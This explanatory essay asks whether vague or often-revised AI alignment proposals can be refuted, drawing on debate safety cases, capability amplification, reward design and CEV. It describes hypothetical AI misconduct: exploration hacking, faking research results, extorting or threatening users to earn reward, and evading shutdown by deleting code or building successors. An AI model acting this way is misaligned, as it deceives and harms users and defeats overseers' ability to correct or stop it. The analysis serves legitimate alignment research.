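# Vague and repeatedly revised AI alignment proposals: can critics refute them?

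## What an alignment proposal is and how a critic could refute one

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its designers or users intend. A system is called aligned if it uses its abilities in line with those intentions, and misaligned if it does not. A chess program that plays badly is weak rather than misaligned. A capable AI research assistant is misaligned if it fakes its results because fake results earned high marks in training, and this fault matters more as the assistant becomes more capable.

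Many proposals for solving the alignment problem exist only as informal prose, and their designers often change them when somebody finds a fault. Some critics complain that such proposals are too vague, or change too quickly, to refute. Defenders reply that the problem is unsolved and that people work on unsolved problems by revising their attempts. Judging this dispute requires knowing what a proposal consists of and what would show that it fails.

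### The parts of a proposal

An alignment proposal is a method for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, together with a claim that the method works. The claim always rests on assumptions, stated or not, about the AI and the people who oversee it.

The method is usually some form of training, in which a developer chooses an objective and rewards the system for scoring well on it. This can go wrong if the objective is a poor stand-in for what the developer wanted, or if the system learns to pursue something that matched the objective during training but differs from it in new situations. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls choosing a good objective outer alignment and getting the system to really pursue it inner alignment, and discusses both for each proposal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a proposal can also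 fail because the training is too hard to carry out or the resulting model is too weak to compete with other AI systems, so a critic may have a good objection even to a method that would produce an aligned system.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out all of these parts in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They address the problem that people cannot reward good answers once an AI system's work is beyond their ability to judge. Their method is to have two AI systems debate the answer to a question, let a human (or a simulation of one) decide who won, and reward the debaters accordingly. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge sees flaws he would have missed alone. They apply this method to an agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research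 paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. Debate training continues throughout.

Their claim that this agent would be safe has four steps:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate in deployment below a somewhat larger fraction, ε.
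4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The steps depend on several assumptions. The AI must not deliberately leave good strategies untried to prevent training from reinforcing them, which researchers call exploration hacking. A debater must not be able to win with a flawed argument when neither side could find the flaw using a feasible amount of computation. The human judges must also reward correct answers reliably enough. Their random errors average out over many debates, but a bias they all share does not.

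The setting must also be one where a single bad decision does limited harm. Buhl and colleagues use a formula to bound the total loss. Let ρ be the largest loss a single bad decision can cause, and k the delay before the next retraining. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T time steps, compared with an aligned system, is at most on the order of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks over time. The formula doesn't help where one decision could be disastrous, because ρ is then enormous.

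A critic can raise specific objections to a proposal that states its parts explicitly. Buhl and colleagues supply one objection to their own proposal. Their debates break an argument into smaller claims, and a dishonest debater might define a word differently from one claim to the next. Each claim would then look sound even though the conclusion was false, and judges who see only the last of these claims might never notice. This objection is a counterexample, a described situation in which the proposal, as stated, gives a bad result. A critic can find a counterexample by reasoning alone, even when the proposal concerns an AI system that nobody has built.

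### What a refutation needs

It is harder to say whether a counterexample of this sort refutes anything, and ciphers make a useful contrast. A cipher is a procedure for scrambling messages with a secret key. Its designers publish the algorithm and state how much work an attacker would need to break it, and outsiders then try to break it with less, which is called cryptanalysis. By the standard that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, an attack counts as a break if it takes less work than brute force, which means trying every possible key. If brute force takes 2¹²⁸ encryptions, an attack that takes 2¹¹⁰ is a break, although nobody could carry out either. A break shows that a scheme fails to do what its designers claimed, so a scheme can be broken only if its designers have claimed something specific about it.

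The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which chooses cryptographic standards through open competitions, requires designers to state what they claim and everything the claim depends on. NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* requires every operation, equation and table needed to implement the algorithm, with concrete values for any adjustable parameter. Designers must supply sample inputs with the correct outputs, so that anyone can check their implementation. They must also state the expected security strength, the known attacks and the limitations. In a later call for signature schemes, NIST barred amendments after the deadline except at specified times. Many alignment proposals lack this kind of specification, which is exact enough that two readers would build and test the same thing.

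A case from 2026 shows how clear a refutation can be under these conditions. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had come through two years of expert review in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher at the AI company, working with its model Claude Mythos Preview, found a better attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For the larger HAWK-512, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) reports a drop from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. That is still far out of reach in practice, but it counts as a break because the scheme was weaker than its designers had said.

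Straznickas and Weis also ran the attack. Their program recovers a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on a single server, so a doubter could repeat the experiment instead of following the mathematics. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on July 29, a day after Anthropic's announcement. They might have tried a patch, a change to a proposal that answers a particular objection. Doubling the key size would have restored the old level of security, but Anthropic points out that large keys would have removed many of the reasons for using HAWK.

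Checking is sometimes harder, even in cryptography. The same project produced an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that uses 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10. The attack builds on earlier ones that assume an attacker can obtain the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of his choice, so nobody will ever run it. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. They could at least be sure what they were checking, because AES has not changed since 2001 and the resources required by the best earlier attack were on record.

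The debater who switches definitions exposes a real weakness, but a critic who points this out still cannot say what it refutes. The claim of Buhl and colleagues allows for some mistakes, so one successful trick does not contradict it. A critic would have to show that such tricks push the error rate past ε, or that an error rate of ε is enough for a disaster. But Buhl and colleagues give ε no value, so a critic cannot show either. The particular form of debate they had in mind was also unpublished when they wrote, and they acknowledged leaving the place for evidence blank at two points in the argument.

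### Schneier's law

Schneier (1998), in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, explained why even careful designers can't find the faults in their own work. Anyone, from a beginner to the best cryptographer, can devise an algorithm that he can't break himself. It is much harder to devise one that nobody else can break after years of trying, and the only way to find out whether an algorithm is that strong is to let the best cryptographers try for years. The writer Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law in 2004. Schneier acknowledges in *Schneier's Law* that the observation is much older. Charles Babbage remarked in 1864 that everyone with a slight knowledge of deciphering believes he can construct a cipher that no one else could read. Schneier's own complaint is that people take their failure to break their own cipher as evidence that it is strong, when it may only show the limits of their skill.

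More testing by the designer does not solve this problem. Ordinary tests catch accidental faults, but a secure product has to survive an opponent who looks for the worst fault and triggers it at the worst moment. This is why Schneier argued in *Security in the Real World* that no amount of trial use will reveal a security flaw.

Schneier extended the law from ciphers to security systems in general, and there is good reason to extend it to alignment too, because a misaligned AI system may behave much like an opponent. To allow for this, Buhl and colleagues assume that each of the agent's mistakes does as much harm as a hostile and competent system could manage, since they cannot tell where the mistakes will fall. A designer who tests his own proposal checks it only against failures he has thought of, and if the system is more capable than he is, he will probably have missed some.

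Outside critics are therefore necessary, but they are scarce. Schneier noted that the best cryptographers are too busy to examine every cipher they receive, so they pick the ones that look interesting or likely to yield a publishable result. He and his colleagues had spent more than 1,000 hours analysing their own cipher, Twofish, and he attributed its strength to that analysis rather than to its design. Few people will put that much effort into a proposal that may have changed by the time they finish.

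### Two ways to escape refutation

A proposal can escape refutation because its designer never fixed what it means. Suppose someone proposes an AI assistant that asks a human before every important action. A critic objects that it will ask so often that people will approve its requests without reading them. The designer answers that "important" covers only a handful of actions. A second critic objects that the assistant might then delete an archive without asking. The designer answers that deleting an archive is obviously important. Each answer is reasonable, and the wording of the proposal has not changed. But the designer has read "important" narrowly for the first critic and broadly for the second, so nobody has been able to test a single reading against both objections.

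A proposal can also escape refutation because its designer changes it after each objection. Suppose the rule for an AI purchasing agent is that it may spend at most $1,000 in one transaction. A critic points out that it could make fifty transactions, so the designer limits it to $1,000 a day. Another critic points out that it could sign a contract today with payment due next year, so the designer forbids contracts. Each of these rules is precise, and critics refuted the first two. Yet the designer always has a current version that nobody has refuted, perhaps only because critics have had little time to examine it.

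Cryptographers know this second character well. Schneier retells a friend's story about an amateur who kept bringing the friend a cipher, changing it each time the friend broke it. Finally the friend put three envelopes on the table and said each contained an attack on the cipher. The amateur could take one, but he was not to return until he had found the other two attacks himself. He never came back. The friend had been able to refute each version, but he ran out of patience.

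The two problems need different responses. A critic of the vague assistant should ask for a specification. The purchasing agent already has one, so its critic should ask how much of the earlier scrutiny still applies to the latest version. Cryptographers have working rules for this. A single proposal can need both responses.

### Three things called a proposal

So far the word "proposal" has covered documents with quite different purposes.

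Some proposals are schemes offered for use, such as HAWK, which its designers wanted people to rely on. The nearest equivalent in alignment is a finished safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. Several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases, or similar documents, for future systems. A flaw in a safety case is a reason not to deploy the system, and a developer who leaves the case's central terms undefined has not shown that the system is safe.

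A sketch offered for discussion requires less trust from readers. Buhl and colleagues use the word "sketch" in their title, describe its details as hypothetical, and say that nobody can yet build a strong argument on it. They also say that the lack of any robust way to rule out exploration hacking is a major gap. A critic who points out that gap only repeats what they already said. A stronger criticism would show that the argument fails even if every gap is filled, or that one of the gaps cannot be filled.

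A research direction is a bet that further work of a certain kind will be useful. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also contains one, since it lists open problems and its authors expect the structure of their argument to carry over to better forms of debate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* grants that a full solution to alignment would need a great deal of work, but holds that progress is possible without one. A counterexample to the current version does little to refute such a bet. A critic would have to show that no version can succeed, or that the work teaches nothing useful along the way. This is hard to show, but a research direction also gives no one grounds to trust an AI system.

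The dispute over vague and changing proposals depends partly on what kind of proposal the critic is judging. A critic may mistake a sketch for a complete scheme and declare it broken, which puzzles designers who never said it worked. The designers can also be at fault if they call the proposal a solution when they want confidence or funding, and a research direction when someone presents a counterexample. They can then claim less for the proposal without changing its text.

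## The complaint that proposals leave too much open to be refuted

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, made a detailed version of this complaint against capability amplification. Paul Christiano designed that proposal and was then a researcher at OpenAI. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) includes Christiano's replies between Yudkowsky's paragraphs, so readers can weigh the objections against the replies.

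Capability amplification starts with a person the developers trust. They train an AI to imitate what that person does in a short stretch of work, such as a day. In the amplification step, many copies of the imitator split a hard question into parts and pass messages to one another, so that the group can answer questions no single copy could. The developers then train a new AI to imitate the whole group using a fraction of the computation, form a group from copies of the new AI, and repeat. If the first imitator is aligned and no later step spoils its alignment, the developers end up with an aligned system far more capable than any human.

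Yudkowsky saw "a lot of free variables" in Christiano's proposal, which are choices it needed but left open, such as how long each copy works, how clever the imitated person is, how exact the imitation must be and how the developers check it. When Yudkowsky raised an objection in conversation, Christiano would give an answer that dealt with it but seemed to make another difficulty worse. Yudkowsky could find no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works". He also warned that he might be attacking a straw version, because he wasn't sure what Christiano had in mind.

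Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano's proposal, for example, depended partly on how long each copy of Christiano could work. Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived copies could do good things. But Christiano had told him that each copy could work for only a day, because the developers could not collect enough training examples if each one took a month. Yudkowsky also understood that a realistic version would start with agents less intelligent than an average person. He asked how agents who know arithmetic in the morning and algebra by the evening could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus. They might manage it by following rules for manipulating symbols, as clerks could carry out a program that none of them understood. But then the agents' good intentions would be useless, because none of them could tell whether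 the program was doing good or harm.

Christiano thought that people who each had little time would still eventually converge on good enough answers. He saw his disagreement with Yudkowsky as a factual one, about whether people can break intellectual work into small pieces, and he proposed to settle it by experiment on simple tasks where they expected different results.

Putting a number on the variable could also narrow the disagreement. In the comments on Yudkowsky's critique, one reader doubted that anybody could safely divide up a problem that would take a competent scientist a year. Another commenter asked whether 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. The reader agreed they probably could, and said his doubt was about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each.

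### How exact the imitation must be

Exactness mattered most to Yudkowsky because he thought it made the proposal safe. Developers who want a program that solves Rubik's cubes can easily check that it solves them, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Training that rewards only what developers can check therefore leaves room for hidden extra behavior. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Christiano's idea excited him because an exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would avoid this problem. Its programs would contain only what the programmer would have put in them.

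Exact imitation is very demanding. Building a program that beats the Go master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar can't tell from his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator, yet cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to imitate a human exactly would probably be smarter than any human. The developers would need this AI for the first step, before the scheme had aligned anything, so they would be relying on an unaligned superintelligence to produce an aligned one. Other developers might also build dangerous AI before this one was ready.

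The obvious answer is to accept a rougher imitation from a weaker AI. How much less safe this is depends on how the imitation differs from the original. Yudkowsky would still trust an AI that behaved exactly like Christiano with five IQ points fewer. He would not trust one that merely passed for human in conversation, since it could do any harm that a human judge would fail to notice. Output that is numerically close to a human's would not be enough either, because a clever adversary can do a lot of damage with small changes. So "exactness" leaves open both how much error to allow and how to measure it.

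Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach did not depend on it. He hoped to catch hidden extras through informed oversight, in which a smarter AI examines a weaker one and has access to the weaker one's inner workings. He would add techniques for finding the situations where an AI would behave worst. An imperfect imitator might then make mistakes all the time without any of them being hostile. He called both informed oversight and finding these worst cases hard problems, and said that if somebody convinced him either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

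Yudkowsky's dilemma about exactness is therefore a good objection to a version of the proposal that Christiano did not hold. Christiano's version depends on oversight working, not on exactness, and Yudkowsky had shown only that making oversight work was difficult.

Much the same happened with another part of the scheme. Yudkowsky had asked how developers could get honest imitations from powerful AIs that might be dishonest. Christiano described training a million varied predictors, hoping that at least one would aim only to predict faithfully. The developers would look for cases where the predictors disagreed, see what a real human did, and discard the predictors that were wrong. Yudkowsky objected that running a million predictors makes everything a million times slower. He also estimated, with some hesitation, that discarding a single dishonest predictor could take 14 million samples, each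 a day of human thought.

Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, but thought far fewer samples would be enough. He had mentioned the "large ensemble" when Yudkowsky asked how anybody could solve the problem, and had listed it as one of three possible techniques, never as a necessary part. Since then he had become pessimistic about ensembles and more hopeful about verification and transparency.

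This exchange supports the complaint, since Yudkowsky had put careful work into refuting an option that its designer had already given up. Christiano acknowledged the trouble he had caused and thanked Yudkowsky for giving him the benefit of the doubt by arguing against so many alternatives. But Christiano was also open about the scheme's problems. Yudkowsky had asked for a slowdown closer to 20-fold than a millionfold, and Christiano volunteered that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the scheme. He called all the difficulties legitimate and largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of them. He did not think they were fatal, because he felt he was making steady progress and because rival approaches to alignment faced most of the same problems.

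Yudkowsky also wrote down what would change his mind. He let D stand for the degree of imperfection that the scheme allows in its imitations, and said that he would take a practical interest if he believed all of the following:

1. Developers can build AIs that imitate people, and groups of such imitations, to within D before somebody else's unaligned AI ends the world.
2. The imitations stay as good as the people they imitate, despite the imperfection.
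3. A group of imitations is capable enough to make a decisive difference to the world's safety, and its members' alignment carries over to the group.
4. Developers can either trust one powerful AI to do the imitating or get honest work out of many untrusted ones, without needing millions of human helpers or an enormous slowdown.

### One setting for every objection

Yudkowsky's conditions must all hold for the same D. A proposal with open choices is a family of schemes, one for each way of making the choices. An objection rules out some of these schemes. A designer can answer it by naming a scheme that it doesn't rule out, but the proposal survives only if at least one scheme withstands every objection.

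Let Sᵢ be the set of settings that meet the i-th of n objections. The designer can answer each objection separately if none of these sets is empty. The family survives if their intersection, S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ, is not empty. The intersection can be empty even when none of the sets is, so the designer may have an answer to every objection and still have no scheme that works.

A toy example with invented numbers shows this. Let e be the exactness of the imitation, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a perfect copy. One critic shows that if e is below 0.9, the imitation lets harmful extras through. Another shows that if e is above 0.6, the imitation needs an AI so powerful that it is dangerous in itself. The designer can satisfy the first critic with e = 0.92 and the second with e = 0.5, but no value of e satisfies both, so the whole family of proposals is refuted.

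If the second critic made a mistake and imitation becomes dangerous only above 0.95, then every value from 0.9 to 0.95 avoids both objections, and the critics haven't refuted the whole family of proposals.

| Exactness e | Safe from hidden extras (at least 0.9) | Safe to build, original limit (at most 0.6) | Safe to build, corrected limit (at most 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
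| 0.8 | no | no | yes |
| 0.92 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.97 | yes | no | no |

The proposal and the form of the objections are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends entirely on where the limits lie. Yudkowsky gave reasons to think that the real limits conflict, as 0.9 and 0.6 do, but he could not say where they were. By his own account, it was not obvious how quickly alignment is lost as imitation becomes less exact. Even a family that survives these objections may contain nothing useful, because the next objection could rule out everything between 0.9 and 0.95.

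Comparing objections two at a time shows whether a proposal can meet them all when each objection sets a minimum or maximum for one variable, but it can fail when an objection limits several variables together. Suppose imitation needs at least 0.6 of the available computing power, checking the imitation also needs at least 0.6, and the two together cannot use more than 1. The developers can meet any two of these requirements by giving 0.6 to imitation and 0.4 to checking, or the reverse, or 0.6 to each if they ignore the total. They cannot meet all three. A designer and a critic who discuss one objection at a time could go on for a long time without noticing the conflict.

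### How to refute a whole family

A critic can refute every version of a proposal in two ways. The first is an impossibility argument, which finds a fault in something all the versions share, so the open choices make no difference. The second is to show that two requirements conflict, as in the toy example.

The signature scheme HAWK had a conflict of this kind, between security and small keys. Critics could see it because the designers had published the possible key sizes and the security they claimed for each. An alignment proposal seldom defines its possible versions this clearly, so a critic who has ruled out every version they can think of may find that the designer has another in mind.

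The burden of proof depends on what each side claims. A designer needs only one working example to show that some version of a proposal works, and he knows best which versions he takes seriously. It is therefore fair to expect anyone who wants others to rely on the proposal to specify one version and defend it against all the objections together. A critic who says only that nobody has done this has nothing more to prove, but one who says that no version can work must rule out every version.

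Yudkowsky begins by saying that he doesn't see a setting that works, and by the end he calls the scheme "fundamentally just not a way" to get an aligned AI unless one already has an aligned superintelligence. His objections justify the first claim but don't fully justify the second, because he had not ruled out Christiano's route through oversight.

But Christiano was not asking anyone to rely on the scheme. He replied that nobody claimed to have finished with the alignment problem, and that the question was which directions were most promising. Yudkowsky agreed that having only partial ideas was normal, and admitted that he could not point to any MIRI paper that would align a powerful AI either. Although Yudkowsky rejected the proposal as a scheme to rely on, he supported it as research and recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use.

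### Critics who have to guess

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI systems that use reinforcement learning, faced a similar problem in 2025. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The code that calculates the reward, called the reward function, therefore strongly influences what the program ends up pursuing. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, expect it to produce superhuman AI.

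In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want rewards to come from measurable events, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, instead of experts' opinions of the AI's proposed actions. They recognise that a single fixed signal would not produce an AI that does whatever its user wants, so they suggest that the reward function could itself be a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, for instance, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would adjust the network over time and correct any misalignment. Silver and Sutton describe this as a sketch of one approach and add that "other approaches may also be possible".

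Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, had to interpret the proposal before he could criticise it. He found the description "a bit vague" and pictured a small learning system inside the reward function. The user presses a button marked "good" or "bad", and the system learns how much weight to give each of, say, 100 signals. He called this interpretation "a big 'if'".

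Byrnes then argued that even a clever way of weighting 100 reward signals wouldn't help, because every combination leads to dangerous behaviour. An AI rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or threaten to kill the user unless they exercise. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's approval to the reward doesn't solve this, since the AI could extort that too. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that human feedback could instead be the only overall reward, with the other signals serving it. Byrnes raised the same objection to that version.

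Critics can make a good case against a vague proposal by showing that it has a fault on every plausible reading, but a series of examples cannot cover every reading. Byrnes invites the authors to write down a reward function and promises to explain how an AI could exploit it, but his promise doesn't prove that he would always succeed.

Byrnes (2025) gives a more general reason in a later essay, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He points out that punishing an AI for lying, which sounds like a good idea, is the same as punishing it for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one, because the reward function can respond only to lies that somebody or something detects. This limitation applies to any reward function that judges an AI by its outward behaviour. The network that Silver and Sutton describe takes the AI's interactions with the user and the environment as its input,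 so the limitation seems to apply to every version of their sketch.

Even this is not a proof, because an AI trained with a faulty reward might still be honest. Byrnes accepts that errors in the reward and errors in what the AI learns from it could cancel out, but sees no reason to expect that. He also thinks a good reward function probably exists. He suspects that the human brain's reward function depends partly on what the brain is planning, in which case Silver and Sutton's sketch would not cover it.

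He also argues that rewarding an AI only for the user's fitness over the next hour might remove its motive to seize control, but would also remove its ability to make good long-term plans. Silver and Sutton present that ability as a great advantage of their approach.

Silver and Sutton have claimed little for the sketch. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he did not claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would need an enormous amount of research. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. That September, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton told a conference that people and organisations who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it. That belief may explain why he is less worried than Byrnes, but it doesn't help anyone choose a reward function.

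*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, also points out that Silver and Sutton do not explain which observations should become rewards, which signal should take priority when two conflict, or how later evidence should revise what the AI has learned.

Byrnes asked them to specify the reward function in pseudocode, an informal outline of the program. That would be a lot to ask of a speculative essay, but Silver now also has a company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company is valued at $5 billion and wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Anyone who builds such a system has to choose a reward function, and outsiders can reasonably ask to see it before they trust the system.

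The complaint about vagueness can also be unfair to researchers who publish their ideas, because those who never say how they would align their systems give critics nothing to call vague. Byrnes calls Silver and Sutton's analysis of rewards "cursory and flawed", but he credits them for having a proposal at all, since most researchers in their field don't have one.

### Plans from AI companies

Critics have made similar complaints about the plans that AI companies publish. OpenAI's article "Our Approach to Alignment Research" described three lines of work: training AI on human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate other AI, and getting AI to do alignment research. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.*, an essay written soon after the release of ChatGPT, compared the article with a management checklist that says goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound.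 The essay argued that OpenAI had not defined "value aligned" precisely enough to put into code, had no good way to measure it, and had not said when it would move from one stage to the next.

The last of these gaps is important because, without a stated condition for moving on, no outsider can show that the company has moved too early. Because the gaps looked hard to fill, the critic also expected the plan to fail. That doesn't follow, since an incomplete plan may still have a version that works.

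The same essay makes a stronger objection, which has the same form as the toy example. The plan needs an AI capable enough to do alignment research but not capable enough to be dangerous. The critic doubted that such a level exists. OpenAI had acknowledged that the least capable AI able to help might already be dangerous, but had not said what it would do in that case.

Critics can be vague too. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.* objected to OpenAI treating toxic or biased answers as misalignment, arguing that the goal of alignment was to keep AI from killing everyone. Christiano replied in the comments that "alignment" had never meant only that, and the critic conceded the point about the word's history. Another commenter thought OpenAI might simply be sharing unfinished work, and commended it for doing so.

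*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) raises a different objection, aimed at the whole industry. It describes every AI company's alignment plan as depending on using AI to solve alignment. The author worries that nobody knows how hard the problem is, that nobody has tried these methods before, and that everyone dies if they fail. He is less worried, but still somewhat so, if alignment turns out to be easy.

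A more detailed plan would not be enough to meet this objection. A company can decide how closely its AI should imitate people or when to begin the next stage of its research, but the difficulty of alignment is an unknown fact, not a free variable that the designer has yet to set. The company can still say how much difficulty its plan could cope with, which results would show that the problem is harder than that, and what it would do then.

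## The complaint that repairs move a flaw instead of removing it

A designer can answer the complaint about vagueness by stating a proposal exactly and correcting each fault that critics find. Some critics then hold the corrections against the proposal. They argue that a patch often blocks one bad outcome but leaves its cause in place, so a similar bad outcome follows. They see a long run of patches as a sign that the cause remains.

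Alignment researchers call a difficulty patch-resistant if they expect most simple solutions to fail and the difficulty to reappear elsewhere. They usually blame either the AI's incentives or the complexity of human values.

Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the AI off, so a capable AI has a reason to avoid shutdown even though nobody gave it that aim. Suppose its developers write a shutdown function and the AI deletes the code. They add a penalty of a million points for deleting the function or stopping it from working. The AI now lets the function run, but writes another one that restarts the AI afterwards. The developers penalise running after a shutdown, and the AI builds a second system to carry on its work while it is off. Each penalty blocks one way of avoiding shutdown, but the AI still has the same reason to avoid it.

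Human values are hard to specify because short descriptions leave so much out. English has a single word for "poisonous", but the boundary between molecules that poison people and those that don't is extremely complicated. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online reference on alignment, uses this example to explain why "do this, but not in a bad way" is much harder to convey to a machine than it sounds.

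### An AI told to make people happy

When a patch blocks an AI's best plan, the next best may be a very similar plan that the patch just fails to cover. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. Its main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined in terms of brain states. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage, but after its programmers make it more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin.

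| The AI plans to | The programmers penalise |
|---|---|
| give people heroin | the AI giving people heroin |
| give people cocaine | the AI giving people any drug on the list of prohibited drugs |
| invent a drug that is not on the list | the AI forcing any mind-altering drug on people |
| build a separate machine to give people heroin | any machine forcing heroin on people |
| pay humans to give people heroin | anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will, with an exception for good psychiatric care |
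| run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | AIs persuading people to use drugs |
| alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates | nothing, because they can no longer edit the AI |

The programmers are very lucky in this story. They see every plan before the AI carries it out, and for a long time the AI doesn't deceive them or resist their changes. After the sixth fix, it goes back to the garbage and all seems well. It thinks of altering brains only once it has become too capable for anyone to edit it against its will.

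More generally, let Uᵢ be the AI's goal in round i and Xᵢ its best plan. The programmers add a penalty Pᵢ that rules out Xᵢ, giving the AI a new goal, Uᵢ₊₁. The AI behaves acceptably until it can think of more plans. Its best plan under Uᵢ₊₁ then closely resembles Xᵢ but narrowly avoids the penalty.

The argument applies only if the AI is searching for plans that satisfy some criterion and there are too many possible plans for the programmers to check them all. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, someone who bans the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. The programmers must also lack an exact definition of what they want. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, even though nobody can list all the good moves, because checkmate has an exact definition.

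Arbital concludes that developers should let an AI choose only from the kinds of plans they have approved, because a list of banned plans will always be incomplete.

### Sixty patches or one rule

The number of patches needed depends on how much each one covers. In an invented example, an AI has 61 plans and always takes the permitted plan with the highest score. The plan its designers want has the lowest score, and the other 60 are harmful. If each patch bans one plan, the designers need 60 patches, and after 59 the AI still does something harmful. If each patch banned six plans without overlap, they would need ten. A single rule against whatever the 60 have in common would be enough. Impact penalties, which lower a plan's score according to how much it changes the world, are an attempt at such a rule. But a rule that covered only 57 of the 60 would fail, because the AI would take one of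 the other three.

Now suppose the AI can at first think of only 12 of the harmful plans. Twelve patches then give it a perfect record in testing. A more capable version that can think of all 60 has 48 harmful plans left to choose from. The designers could not have learned this from the test results, because the AI would have behaved the same way if only those 12 harmful plans had existed.

A proposal can build up the same kind of record. If it has 60 faults and its critics have found 12, the designer can patch those 12 and truthfully say that it survives every objection raised so far. This is weak evidence that the proposal is sound if each patch answers only the objection that prompted it. The evidence is stronger if the patches also answer objections nobody had thought of, which a critic can check by trying close variants of the faults already fixed. Needing 12 patches is also a reason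 to expect more faults, because the designer didn't foresee those 12.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which describes Yudkowsky's own best-known proposal, warns against taking a dozen tries at defining a project's goal, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first one "all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

### A later version with a flaw of its own

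Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is a goal for a superintelligence whose builders already know how to give it any goal they choose. The AI would do what people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, but only where most of them would then agree. If nearly everyone would want to survive but they would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI would protect their lives and do nothing about the toppings.

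When a disagreement is harder to leave alone, a simple vote could let many people who hardly care overrule a few who care a great deal. Arbital therefore borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates negotiate and can use most of their limited influence on the decisions that matter most to them. A small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could then prevent it, since few other people would gain much from it.

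Bostrom had designed the model in 2009 to help someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Its delegates must negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, so even a tiny faction appears to have some chance of getting everything it wants. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this rule can let a few fanatics harm others when the delegates represent people. If the fanatics want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible, their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless the others offer them something better. The heretics' delegates must treat that vote as a real danger, so they agree to a lesser punishment, which can still be horrific if the AI can think of something far worse.

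Yudkowsky gave an example in which 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven counts as +1, hell as −100 and nothing at all as 0, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to an ordinary person, even if everybody else agrees on heaven. This is less than 0, so ordinary people do better to let the 1% have the entire future in return for not being harmed. If hell were 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth −99.01, and ordinary people would accept guaranteed suffering almost as bad as the hell in the first example to avoid it.

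Yudkowsky added this example to the Arbital page in 2023, in a note crediting Cederborg. He agreed that the flaw was more than enough reason not to negotiate from a lottery. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot it, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for ordinary humans to attempt anyway.

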